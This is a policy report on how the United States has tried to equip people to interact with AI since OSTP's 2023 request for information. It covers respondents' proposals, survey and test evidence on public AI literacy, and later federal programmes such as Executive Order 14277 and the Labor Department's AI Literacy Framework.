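# Equipping Everyone to Interact with AI in Work, Personal and Civic Life

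## What did the White House ask in 2023, and what answers did it get?

Most people use artificial intelligence (AI) without having studied it. They ask a chatbot to improve a letter, a filter sorts their email, and an employer's software may rank their job application before anyone reads it. AI literacy is the usual name for the basic knowledge and skill people need to recognise, use and judge AI systems, without being able to build them. The US government has had a duty to spread something like it for several years. According to *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, lawmakers used the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to tell the president to support education that prepares workers and the general public to "create, use, and interact with AI systems".

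In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology, asked the public for input on a National AI Strategy, a plan for how the whole country would gain from AI while limiting its risks. It used a request for information (RFI), a non-binding notice in which an agency invites anyone to answer listed questions before it writes a policy. OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 26 May. It listed 29 questions, and respondents had until 7 July to answer any of them in up to ten pages.

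### Question 16 and its place in the request

Question 16 asked what the United States could do to make sure that everyone is "equipped to interact with AI systems" in their "professional, personal, and civic" lives. OSTP put it under the heading "Bolstering democracy and civic participation" with two other questions. Question 14 is about using AI to strengthen civic engagement and people's dealings with their government, and Question 15 is about the dangers AI poses to democracy, including the effects of AI-generated content on elections and education.

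The notice covers jobs in a separate, longer list of questions. Question 18 asks about the productivity and capabilities of American workers, Question 20 about protecting workers and disruption in the labour market, and Question 22 about careers in AI and preparation for jobs that AI changes. Respondents could therefore discuss job training there. This layout suggests that OSTP was thinking of citizens at least as much as employees, such as people who have to tell whether a campaign video is genuine or who deal with a government agency through a chatbot. The heading is only weak evidence of intent, and "professional" comes first among the three areas the question lists. Still, an answer that offers only job skills leaves out personal and civic life, which OSTP also named.

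"Interact with" is broader than "use" because it also covers people affected by AI without opening an app, such as someone whose benefits claim was rejected by an algorithm.

### What AI literacy means

The phrase "AI literacy" appears nowhere in the notice. Respondents brought it in, and they meant different things by it. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank that promotes the use of data and AI in business and government, defined it in its comment as "the ability to understand how AI-enabled technologies like machine learning work", how people can solve problems with them, and what consequences they have. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of 26 outside experts that Congress set up in the 2020 act to advise the president, took a different line a few months later. In NAIAC's *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (2023)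 the definition is "a basic understanding of the benefits, risks and opportunities of AI" and of its effect on daily life. The Center's version starts with the technology, NAIAC's with what the technology does to people. (The Labor Department has since written a definition of its own.)

Neither covers everything in Question 16. AI literacy has at least four parts, and a person can have one without the others:

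- Knowing how AI works, for instance that a chatbot composes its replies from patterns in the text that its developers trained it on. The Center puts this first. NAIAC's definition asks for little of it.
- Using AI. The Center includes this as problem-solving, and adds that AI-literate people make better decisions about how and when to use the technology. NAIAC's own sentence leaves it out, but the committee also quoted a 2020 definition by the researchers Long and Magerko, in which people use AI as a tool online, at home and at work.
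- Judging what AI produces, which includes noticing when an answer is wrong. The Center does not mention it. NAIAC has it only at second hand, from a definition it adapted from Long and Magerko: the ability to "use, monitor and critically evaluate AI output".
- Understanding decisions that AI makes about you: knowing that a system has scored, ranked or refused you, and what you can do next. NAIAC comes nearest here. It treated the ability to spot AI in use as part of literacy, and awareness as a precondition for everything else. The Center's word "consequences" could stretch this far, though nothing in its answer to Question 16 does.

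This distinction matters for job seekers, for example. An applicant can expertly use a chatbot to write a covering letter and catch the chatbot's mistakes, yet not know that another system has rejected the letter.

### The answers

In the week after the deadline, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported 491 comments. A few organisations' letters can't represent them all, but the organisations that wrote the most about Question 16 disagree, and their disagreement is instructive.

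The Center for Data Innovation wrote that many Americans lack a concrete understanding of AI and have become afraid of it because of "myths" that circulate online and in the media. It said AI literacy would let more of them understand and use the technology at work, in their personal lives and in civic life. The Center wanted OSTP to guide a five-year strategic plan for AI education, separate from anything in the Department of Education, with AI literacy and worker retraining among its priorities. It proposed modeling the plan on the existing federal plan for STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) education and suggested that an interagency working group carry out the literacy part.

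The planning proposal is concrete, but the diagnosis behind it is weak. The Center cited nothing in its answer for the claim that myths cause the fear, and Pew Research Center figures that NAIAC quoted cast doubt on it. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and public knowledge of AI is unlikely to have fallen enough in eight months to explain that rise. NAIAC itself wrote only that a lack of literacy "may be one cause" of the growing concern.

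Another case in the Center's letter also suggests that myths about AI are not always the problem. In 2018 Boston's public schools had researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology build an algorithm to plan bus routes and school starting times. By the Center's account, it cut 50 of 650 buses and $5 million from the budget, and it divided the convenient starting times equally among racial groups, where the old timetable had favoured wealthier and whiter schools. Parents protested with signs reading "families over algorithms", and the district dropped the algorithm. The Center, following the law professor Ellen Goodman, called this scapegoating, because people blamed the algorithm for a dispute about fairness and disruption that might have broken out anyway. If so, teaching parents about machine learning would not have settled the dispute, because they objected to the timetable.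 The Center concluded that such systems earn legitimacy when officials involve the community throughout. This answers the civic part of Question 16 well, but the Center gave it under Question 9, on equity.

IEEE-USA, which represents about 180,000 engineers, scientists and related professionals, sent something closer to a checklist. Palacio (2023), its president, offered five points on Question 16:

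1. Digital literacy, through accessible resources and training on AI.
2. AI topics in school curricula, with coding and hands-on learning.
3. Lifelong learning through online courses and vocational programmes.
4. Broadband and affordable internet access for underserved communities.
5. Partnerships between government, educational institutions and industry to create training programmes, internships and apprenticeships.

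The list's heading is "Promoting economic growth and good jobs". This may be a copying error, since that heading comes directly after Question 16 in OSTP's notice, but it suits the list. Broadband and basic digital literacy would help people in their personal lives, but none of the five points is about civic life. Palacio put his civic proposals under Question 15: public awareness campaigns, and teaching in critical thinking and media literacy. Under Question 1, he also wanted developers to disclose what their systems can do, where they fail and how they may be biased, so that consumers could choose between them. His answers to Questions 1, 15 and 16 together come much closer to what OSTP asked in Question 16 than his answer to that question alone.

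Data & Society, an independent institute that studies the social effects of data and AI, did not organize its response by question number. Its *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information* (2023) modeled its education proposal on the space race of the 1960s, when the United States put a billion dollars into redesigning the science curriculum. The institute wanted computer science for every student, from elementary school to professional training, "based on foundational science—and not company training programs", with federal money for curricula and for training and hiring teachers. It did not explain its objection to company courses, though the letter's wider aim was to have AI serve the public and not "Big Tech". Foundational computer science covers more than AI literacy, but schools would need a generation to reach the whole population, and adults who had left education would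 get little from the proposal beyond job retraining.

Education was one of six proposals in that letter, and most of the others would protect people regardless of what they knew. Data & Society asked federal agencies to apply the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles OSTP issued in October 2022, and asked for enforceable rights to back it. It wanted to ban police from using software that supposedly detects emotions. It also proposed that a doctor give an opinion on every medical decision, that call centres have staff to deal with benefits decisions, and that a hiring manager have the final say on any ranking of candidates. The Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank, also wanted to turn the Blueprint into binding law, and proposed a national jobs plan.

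The Center for Data Innovation thought AI systems were mostly fine and the public was misinformed about them. It called OSTP's existing guidance on data privacy "overly stringent". Data & Society disagreed, and thought that some of the systems were harmful and that better public understanding would not fix them. Neither letter compared the benefits of teaching people about AI with the benefits of legal protection.

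Some better-known respondents focused more narrowly on producing enough specialists. According to MeriTalk, Google concentrated on the federal government's own AI workforce and a broader supply of talent for it. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, asked for immigration reform so that foreign STEM graduates could stay. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, wanted better STEM education at all levels. Of these proposals, only better STEM education would reach ordinary pupils, and none would do much for adults who work outside technology.

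### NAIAC's recommendations

NAIAC produced the fullest plan for ordinary adults. In June 2023, while OSTP's request was open, the committee held its own briefing sessions with civil rights, disability, union and community leaders. It published its paper on AI literacy that November.

NAIAC's main proposal was a national AI literacy campaign that government, companies and non-profit groups would run together. Local organisations would design programmes for their own communities, and a central website and app would list what was available. The campaign would prioritise students, workers, underrepresented communities and the adults most likely to lose their jobs to AI. About a fifth of American households had no internet at home, so NAIAC also wanted offline activities.

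The committee asked companies to pay for training not tied to a product, and it explained why, which Data & Society had not done. It found that existing digital literacy programmes teach basic internet use or the sponsoring company's tools, but do not explain what AI is or what benefits and risks it brings to daily life. Someone who has learned to use one firm's chatbot may write good prompts but know nothing about systems that screen tenants or choose what appears in a news feed.

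To raise money, NAIAC proposed an AI Literacy Fund modelled on the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet access. The literacy fund is the weakest part of the plan because companies that develop or deploy AI would choose whether to contribute, whereas telecommunications companies must pay into the Universal Service Fund. As an alternative, NAIAC suggested asking Congress to consider raising revenue. It also wanted federal agencies to open existing grants to AI literacy work, which would have needed no new money.

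The most original part is the choice of channels. NAIAC wanted public libraries, museums and broadcasters to reach people who would never enrol in a course. It wanted unions such as the AFL-CIO to demand AI literacy training in contract negotiations, and professional bodies for doctors, lawyers and social workers to build AI literacy into licensing and continuing education. A licensing rule has more force than a campaign because a doctor who skips required training can lose the right to practise. It also protects patients and clients who have learned nothing about AI.

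In the briefings, representatives of people with disabilities and of LGBTQ+ groups asked for guidance on how to find out whether AI had made a decision about them, especially a discriminatory one. NAIAC recorded this request in an appendix, but none of its four recommendations addresses it. A literacy campaign may have been the wrong place for it, because people can't work out from general knowledge whether a particular landlord or agency used AI and need someone to tell them.

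In a disclaimer after the paper's background section, the drafters called the document "non-decisional" and said it offered no formal recommendations. NAIAC's (2025) document archive nonetheless lists it as a recommendation, so the disclaimer probably applies only to the background. The distinction made little practical difference because NAIAC could only advise.

### What became of the comments and the strategy

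On a 2024 web page, *Make Your Voice Heard*, the White House wrote that the comments had informed "the AI Executive Order and other executive actions", but it did not name any comment or any change that one had led to. President Biden signed the order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023, giving federal agencies more than 100 tasks. One educational result was EducateAI, an initiative to fund educators who create AI teaching from kindergarten to undergraduate level. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) linked the initiative to the order's instruction to prioritise "AI-related workforce development", whereas OSTP had placed its question about equipping people to interact with AI under democracy.

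The White House seems never to have published the National AI Strategy. It did not mention one when it explained what the comments had been for. GAO's chronology of federal action on AI includes Biden's order, two memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI, and the next president's orders, but no Biden strategy. This evidence is indirect, because GAO was only giving examples, but it would probably have included a published national strategy.

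President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to Stanford HAI, a university institute that had been tracking the order. At the start of the new term, NAIAC (2025) listed "AI Awareness and Literacy" second among ten priorities. It again proposed a national campaign, which suggests that nobody had run the first one, but the purpose was now narrower. Susan Gonzales, who led the committee's work on literacy, described the aim as "simply to raise curiosity and hopefully to lower fear" in FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025). That is close to what the Center for Data Innovation had wanted in 2023.

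The Trump White House released a national plan, the AI Action Plan, in July 2025. It had gathered a new set of comments for the plan, more than 10,000 according to a source that the House Science Committee (2026) cited. By then Trump had also signed Executive Order 14277 on AI education.

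## How well do people understand the AI they use?

In July 2023, 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. By February 2026, 44% were using it, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and 49% were using a chatbot of any kind. About half of those chatbot users used one daily.

### What people use chatbots for

Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. The table sorts the uses in that survey by the three parts of life in Question 16.

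| Part of life | Use of chatbots | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks at work | 38% (of those in paid work) |
| Personal | Searching for information | 42% |
| Personal | Fun or entertainment | 25% |
| Personal | Creating or editing images or videos | 24% |
| Personal | Medical advice | 20% |
| Personal | Diet and fitness information | 20% |
| Personal | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
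| Personal | Companionship | 4% |
| Civic | Getting news | 13% |

The 13% figure is likely too low for civic use as a whole. News is the only civic use on the list, and someone who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure would probably call that searching for information. A poll taken before the 2026 midterm elections also suggests that civic use is higher. In the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), which the forum ran with the polling company Morning Consult, 44% of adults said they were likely to fact-check a candidate with a chatbot, and a third said they were likely to ask one which candidate best matched their views. Many fewer may have gone on to do so.

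Chatbot use varies most by age. *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's report on the February survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, against 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. One in five adults under 30 had turned to a chatbot for emotional support. Upper-income adults were also more likely to use chatbots than lower-income adults (66% against 41%). The report has no breakdown by education, and income is only a rough substitute. Men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots, but more men used them every day (27% against 20%).

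About half of adults don't use chatbots, mostly by choice. Of these non-users, 60% cited lack of interest as a major reason and 54% cited worries about their personal information. Only 29% cited not knowing how, so lessons in using a chatbot would remove a major obstacle for only a minority of them. But people who avoid chatbots still encounter AI. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had.

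### Why understanding is harder to measure

Most researchers measure AI literacy by asking people to rate their own ability. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 13 self-report scales and only three performance tests, which have right and wrong answers.

*Meta-Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale* (Koch and Carolus, 2024) includes the self-report item "I can tell if I am dealing with an application based on artificial intelligence," and people rate this ability from 0 to 10. But anyone who fails to recognise AI doesn't know what they have missed. For example, a tenant who never realised that software had scored his application has no reason to give himself a low rating.

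Surveys of AI use also depend on what respondents recognise as AI. In February 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they interacted with AI at least once a day. In April, 18% of the 1,000 Americans surveyed by YouGov (2026) said they used AI tools daily, even though the question gave recommendation systems and voice assistants as examples. (A heading on YouGov's page puts daily use at over four in five, but 81% is the share who had ever used AI.) Differences in wording and samples may explain part of the gap, but neither figure shows how often AI affects respondents.

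A performance test avoids this because confidence can't raise the score. In one question from *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024), test-takers choose which of four statements best describes a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The correct answer is that it produces text by predicting the next word from the words before it. The wrong answers are that it summarises large amounts of web content, translates text into several languages at once, or fills in templates. In a pilot with 200 students, 27% answered correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The students had little idea how the technology works, though 90% knew that generative AI is good at producing human-like text.

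Performance tests also have weaknesses, the worst being that their answers become outdated as AI changes. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, gave an established test to people on a US Navy robotics course and found that some questions were out of date. One relied on the assumption that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems. Another suggested that ironic remarks could be used to identify an AI, but current chatbots understand irony well. GLAT is newer but has a similar problem. One of its questions, about up-to-date financial news, is based on the idea that a model has no information from after its training ended, but many chatbots now search the web.

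It is also unclear whether people who know facts about AI use it well. Bogart and colleagues therefore wrote questions about workplace situations. In one, engineers' maintenance reports contain vague entries such as "mechanical issue", and the trainee has to work out how this affects an AI model that predicts landing gear failures. Scores on these questions correlated more closely with performance on two of three practical tasks than scores on the general test did. Only ten people had complete results, so the finding justifies little more than trying such questions elsewhere.

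### Two performance tests

The Scale of Artificial Intelligence Literacy for All (SAIL4ALL) is the only one of the three performance tests in Lintner's review that targets the general adult population. The other two are for university and middle-school students. SAIL4ALL covers four themes: what AI is, what it can do, how it works and how people should use it. People either mark statements true or false or answer on a five-point scale that also captures their confidence. Lintner counted 56 statements, while Bogart and colleagues counted 52, perhaps because they used different versions. Either format takes about nine minutes.

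SAIL4ALL's true/false format was tried on 619 people and its five-point format on 393, with an average age of about 46 in both groups. That makes it more relevant to the whole population than tests developed on students. Lintner found strong evidence that scores relate to other measures as expected, but inconsistent evidence that the statements within each theme measure the same thing. The review found no check of whether ordinary adults thought the content was relevant and clear. There were also signs of a ceiling effect, with questions so easy that many people get top marks. On the true/false version, people who know nothing will get about half the answers right by guessing. SAIL4ALL is therefore probably better at finding adults who know very little than at ranking those who know more.

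The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) is narrower, with 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI, covering knowledge, use, evaluation and ethics. In one, students choose what to do with a chatbot's summary of a research paper, and the correct answer is to check it against the paper. Jin and colleagues began with 25 questions and dropped five because strong students did little better on them than weak ones. They then tested 355 students on the remaining 20. The answers were reasonably consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. The test was most precise for students slightly below average and less useful for telling strong students apart.

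Jin and colleagues also tested whether GLAT scores predict how well people perform with a chatbot. They recruited 83 students with backgrounds in medicine, nursing and other health fields. Each studied three charts of how nurses had worked in a simulated ward, wrote a 100-word answer and took a six-question quiz. The students did this first alone, then again with new data and a chatbot to help. The researchers predicted each student's score with the chatbot from their GLAT score, their self-rated ChatGPT skills, their score without help and their score on a separate test of chart reading.

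Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot. Students who rated their own ChatGPT skills higher did slightly worse, but that difference could easily be due to chance. This is useful evidence against relying on self-ratings, though the GLAT result is fragile. It comes from one task and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and skill at reading charts was a stronger predictor (0.32). It also provides little evidence about whether GLAT predicts how well somebody would handle medical advice at home or a fake campaign video.

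### What people know

The broadest data by education comes from May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (2023) reported that 32% of 5,101 adults knew that LLMs base their answers on word patterns learned from internet text. More than half said they weren't sure. The share who knew was 49% among college graduates and 17% among people with a high school education or less. It was 45% among adults under 30 and 15% among those 65 and over. Public knowledge has probably risen since. A 2023 quiz can't show whether these gaps have closed, but older and poorer adults still use chatbots least, so they have had less chance to learn from practice.

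In YouGov's survey of 7 April 2026, only 34% of respondents correctly identified what "LLM" stands for, and 48% weren't sure. Generation Z, the youngest adults, did best at 60%, compared with 18% of baby boomers. Among daily AI users, 41% got it right. This might suggest that using AI teaches people little about it, though the seven-point difference from the public as a whole is uncertain because only about 180 respondents used AI daily.

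A vocabulary question is weak evidence of competence because it tests only a small part of knowing how AI works. Someone can pick up the phrase "large language model" from the news and still believe that a chatbot looks up every answer in a database. People who have never heard the phrase may nonetheless check any drug dose a chatbot gives them with a pharmacist.

GLAT gives a fuller picture, but only of students. *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students* (Finney, Mehou and colleagues, 2026) reports average GLAT scores of 54% among 3,037 new students at James Madison University and 63% among 3,709 at Auburn University. The researchers called both scores low, but that is a matter of judgement, since scores on a multiple-choice test depend on how hard the questions are. At Auburn, students took the test online and unsupervised, and knew that it wouldn't affect their grades.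 Some may have clicked through it without reading, or asked a chatbot for the answers.

Scores hardly differed between students in different subjects, which supports teaching AI literacy to all students, not just those outside technical fields. This is consistent with the education gap Pew found in 2023, because everyone in the sample was about to start university.

American students may also overrate themselves. Finney and colleagues describe an earlier study that tested the general AI knowledge of more than 1,500 university students in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Americans scored lowest of the three groups but reported more confidence in their ability with AI. If adults in general also overrate themselves, confidence surveys will overstate how well equipped the public is. In Pew's February survey, 37% of chatbot users were very or extremely confident in their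 ability to use chatbots, and only 16% lacked confidence.

### Whether people check the answers

People's habits in using AI may matter more than their knowledge of it. In an online poll of 1,501 adults by the Washington AI Network and Morning Consult, conducted from 27 to 30 May 2026, about one in four said they had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. Among the 18% who use AI several times a day, roughly 270 respondents, the figure was 58%.

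The 58% figure for heavy users does not show that they are careless, because someone who asks a chatbot fifty questions a week has many more chances to leave an answer unchecked than someone who asks two. Heavy users were also more likely to say they always check AI's answers (34%, compared with 15% of all adults). The poll did not separate serious advice from trivial advice, such as a pancake recipe, which few people would verify.

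The network's announcement also says that fewer than a third of users check consistently, which looks like a mistake. The 15% who always check and the 18% who mostly do add up to 33%, but these appear to be shares of all adults, a third of whom had never used a chatbot. Among those who had used one, about half check always or most of the time.

The poll may overstate how much Americans rely on AI. It found that 28% had used a chatbot in the past week for information about a symptom or medication, whereas in Pew's survey three months earlier only 20% ever used one for medical advice. The poll's broader wording and growth in use may partly explain the difference. But Pew recruits its panel by random sampling and interviews some members by telephone, so its figures are probably more reliable. Both surveys rely on people's own accounts, and people may claim to check more than they do.

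### Noticing AI that decides about you

Pew Research Center's published questions and the findings released by YouGov and the Washington AI Network are nearly all about AI that people choose to use or own. They don't show whether people notice when AI scores, ranks or refuses them. Many people may not think of AI as doing these things. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% of adults named chatbots and 1% mentioned anything to do with work or jobs.

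GLAT comes closer, with a question about using AI to screen job applications. In the pilot, 69% of students knew that such a system could repeat biases from past hiring. But the question states that AI is doing the screening, so it doesn't test whether students would notice the AI themselves.

An ordinary survey couldn't fill this gap, because researchers would also need to know whether AI had played a part in each decision. They would have to compare what applicants thought had happened with records from the employer, landlord or agency.

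## What has the United States done since to prepare people?

Most of the current federal effort goes back to Executive Order 14277, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can direct how they use the powers and money they already have, but only Congress can give them more. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), is mostly about school pupils, their teachers and young people preparing for work.

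### How Executive Order 14277 works

Trump set up a White House task force chaired by OSTP's director, so the office that asked Question 16 in 2023 now leads the programme. The other members include the secretaries of education, labor, energy and agriculture and the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research and science education.

The task force itself had to plan a national AI competition for pupils and teachers. It also had to find companies, universities and non-profit groups to help develop online materials that teach "foundational AI literacy and critical thinking skills" from kindergarten to twelfth grade (K-12). It had 180 days from announcing the first partnerships to get the materials it funded ready for classrooms.

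Individual departments had 90 or 120 days for most of their tasks:

- The Education Department had to explain within 90 days how schools could spend federal grants on AI, and within 120 days to start favouring AI in its grants for teacher training.
- The Labor Department had 120 days to start expanding apprenticeships in AI occupations, encourage states to spend workforce funds on AI skills for young people, and favour grant applicants that offered AI courses to high school students. Industries would write national apprenticeship standards, which an employer could adopt without registering its own.
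- The NSF had 120 days to give priority to research on AI in education. It also had to use existing programmes to train teachers.
- The Agriculture Department had 120 days to promote AI education through 4-H, its network of youth clubs, and the Cooperative Extension System, which brings university advice to local communities. Extension is the order's best route to adults who are neither studying nor looking for work.

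None of this came with new money. Agencies had to use existing grants and programmes, and the whole order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning the money Congress approves each year. An agency can favour applicants who propose AI-related work in a grant competition it already planned to hold, but unless Congress enlarges the budget, funding them leaves less for other applicants.

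The order also mixes teaching about AI with using AI to teach. It required the Education Department's grant guidance to cover AI-based teaching materials, tutoring and careers advice. Two of the four purposes it lists for teacher-training grants are about preparing teachers to teach AI, and the other two are cutting paperwork and improving how teachers are trained and evaluated. A district could therefore spend grant money on an AI mathematics tutor, and its pupils might learn more mathematics without learning how the tutor works or when it goes wrong.

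### What agencies and companies delivered

The departments mostly kept to the timetable. The dates of the Education and Labor documents come from *The U.S. Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* (Mack and Stockton, 2026), the notice that introduced the framework described below.

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on using education grants for AI | 22 July 2025 | Letter to schools and other grant recipients, 22 July 2025 |
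| Preference for AI in teacher-training grants | 21 August 2025 | Proposal for a general AI priority in education grants, 21 July 2025 |
| Encouragement to spend workforce funds on AI skills | 21 August 2025 | Guidance letter, 26 August 2025 |
| Plan for the student challenge | 22 July 2025 | Launch in August 2025, national awards on 9 June 2026 |

The Labor Department's letter was five days late. Trump's order had mentioned workforce funds for young people, and in the letter the department encouraged states to spend them on adults too.

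The school materials are harder to trace. The task force named none on the White House's *AI education* page and promised only that more information was "coming soon". Much of what exists comes from companies that signed the White House's Pledge to America's Youth, a promise to provide free resources for AI education. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, promised to help train 1,000 teachers and teach AI skills to half a million students by 2029. In October 2026 it launched a free 12-hour online course for teachers with the University of Missouri–St. Louis and a local school district. If Scale AI meets its student target, it will reach about 1% of the roughly 50 million public-school pupils in the United States.

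No one seems to have published a count of the teachers or workers trained under the federal programme, and company figures are a poor substitute. OpenAI reported that more than 4 million people had engaged with its Academy, a collection of courses and workshops, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026). But "engaged" could mean opening a single guide, and the Academy began seven months before Trump signed the order. About 1,600 teachers, administrators and district leaders attended OpenAI's workshops in eight cities, which is a firmer number.

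*White House Honors AI Challenge Winners as Tech Backlash Grows* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 499 teachers, principals and district leaders from December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly eight in ten said that high school students in their district were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly, and 73% said the same of grades six to eight. But even a single lesson would justify that answer, and some districts probably started teaching about AI before the order.

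More than 20,000 students entered the first Presidential AI Challenge, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Honors America's Next Generation of Top AI Talent* (2026). That is roughly one for every 2,500 public-school pupils, so the contest can inspire schools but can't educate a generation. Students either proposed a way for AI to help with a problem in their community or built something that would. Six student teams won, with these projects:

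- a homework helper
- an app that advises children about bullying
- an app that helps people repair things instead of replacing them
- a tool that detects run-down streets from street-view images
- a tool that helps investigators identify hotel rooms from photographs
- a navigation aid for visually impaired people

Two educator entries also won. In one, Carrie Robledo, a North Carolina teacher, had second-graders train a model to identify insects. This is a good way to teach seven-year-olds how AI works, because they can see that the model depends on the examples they give it.

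Lisa O'Masta, who runs the education company Learning.com, liked that the contest treated students as builders. But she doubted that they had fully examined the risks, since many entries dealt with sensitive subjects where privacy, bias and accuracy matter. For example, if a city used a tool like the street-view project to decide where to send inspectors, its mistakes would affect residents who had no say in its use. Karim Meghji, head of the non-profit CodeAI (formerly Code.org), compared the contest to learning physics by throwing rocks without reading the book. Both lead organisations that provide the kind of teaching they found missing, and the contest guidebook did include questions about responsible use. Still, a contest rewards a working idea, which a student can have without understanding much about the underlying model.

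### The Labor Department's AI Literacy Framework

The Department of Labor published the closest thing to a national curriculum for adults on 13 February 2026. It defines AI literacy as a set of basic competencies that let people "use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly", with a primary focus on generative AI. There are five content areas:

1. **Understand AI principles.** For example, an AI system generates its answers from statistical patterns, so the same question can produce different answers.
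2. **Explore AI uses.** Workers see what the tools can do in their own field, such as transcribing audio or drafting a report.
3. **Direct AI effectively.** A worker who wants a useful draft states its audience, purpose and tone, then improves it with follow-up instructions.
4. **Evaluate AI outputs.** Workers check claims against trusted sources to catch outdated references and invented facts.
5. **Use AI responsibly.** Workers learn, for instance, which confidential information they must not type into a chatbot.

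Seven principles cover how to teach AI skills. Courses should let people practise on real tasks, use examples from the learner's own job, and develop human skills such as critical thinking alongside AI skills. Providers should first deal with any lack of devices, broadband or basic computer skills, and show learners where to go next. They should also prepare the managers, trainers and careers advisers who will help others, and keep courses easy to update.

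The framework is voluntary, and Mack and Stockton present it as guidance that state agencies, colleges and other training providers can use in whole or in part. The department sets no test that learners must pass. This flexibility is sensible because a fixed syllabus would quickly become outdated, as some questions in AI literacy tests have. But it also means that two courses can both claim to follow the framework and have little in common.

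The framework covers three of the four parts of AI literacy set out earlier well: knowing how AI works, using it and judging what it produces. Its content areas omit the fourth, understanding decisions that AI makes about you. "Decision-support systems" appear among the uses of AI, but the worker in that example uses the system's risk assessments and forecasts rather than being assessed. Elsewhere the department suggests that careers advisers learn how AI affects job searches. This could include software that ranks applicants, though the department doesn't mention it.

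The department chose generative AI because it considers these tools the most transformative and widespread, and because people often use "AI" to mean generative AI. The second reason is weak. Pew's surveys suggest that people think of chatbots first and rarely of AI in hiring, which is a reason to teach them about the kinds of AI they overlook.

On 24 March 2026 the Department of Labor turned the five areas into a free course called "Make America AI-Ready". Anyone can enrol by texting "READY" to 20202, and the course takes ten minutes a day for seven days. Text messages suit people who have no laptop or only limited internet access, but some daily challenges use online tools, such as a Google drawing game and a music generator, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOL's AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout*. Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer,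 told the outlet a week after the launch that feedback had been "tremendous", but gave no enrolment figures.

Seventy minutes is enough to explain what a prompt is and why chatbots make things up, but it leaves little time for practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing the Colorado Applied AI Workforce Initiative* (2026) makes this point about crash courses in general, arguing that jobseekers, local public workers and staff of small organisations need to practise choosing suitable tasks, protecting data and testing outputs. The department describes its course as a starting point, which is consistent with this view if people can continue their training afterwards.

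### "Super intelligence" and the 2027 challenge

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and SI means whatever the law already defines as AI. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser and OSTP's director, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

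The new name makes AI literacy harder to teach. AI developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, whereas the legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Even a crude program that sorts job applications fits that definition. A pupil who hears such a program called super intelligence may be less likely to question its results, even though the Labor Department tells workers in its own framework not to treat AI as a final authority. This is a guess, and some people may ignore the name.

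The student contest is now the Presidential SI Challenge. For the 2027 round, which the White House announced in October, schools can also earn a First Lady Seal of SI Readiness. To earn it, a school must complete a mix of simple and complex milestones and submit evidence, according to ORISE, the science education institute that hosts the contest's website. Schools can sign up until 18 December 2026 and have until 30 April 2027 to finish, according to *Melania Trump details "super intelligence" initiative for American students* (Giella, 2026). The seal may do more than the contest for ordinary pupils, because the school itself has to prepare and can't rely on one gifted team. How much pupils learn will depend on which milestones their school completes.

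Melania Trump, who leads both schemes, told an interviewer that she uses AI for research but that "we need to be vigilant and not believe everything" it produces.

### Why work comes first

Measured against Question 16, the federal programme covers work thoroughly, with apprenticeships, workforce grants, a framework written for workers and a course advertised to them. It covers personal life less thoroughly. The text-message course mentions planning a week and making sense of a confusing form, and habits such as checking facts are useful anywhere, but the framework has nothing specific on medical advice or emotional support from a chatbot. The surgeon general's office warned in May 2026 that using chatbots for companionship harms young people, as Langreo and Prothero note, but the warning was in a health advisory about screen time.

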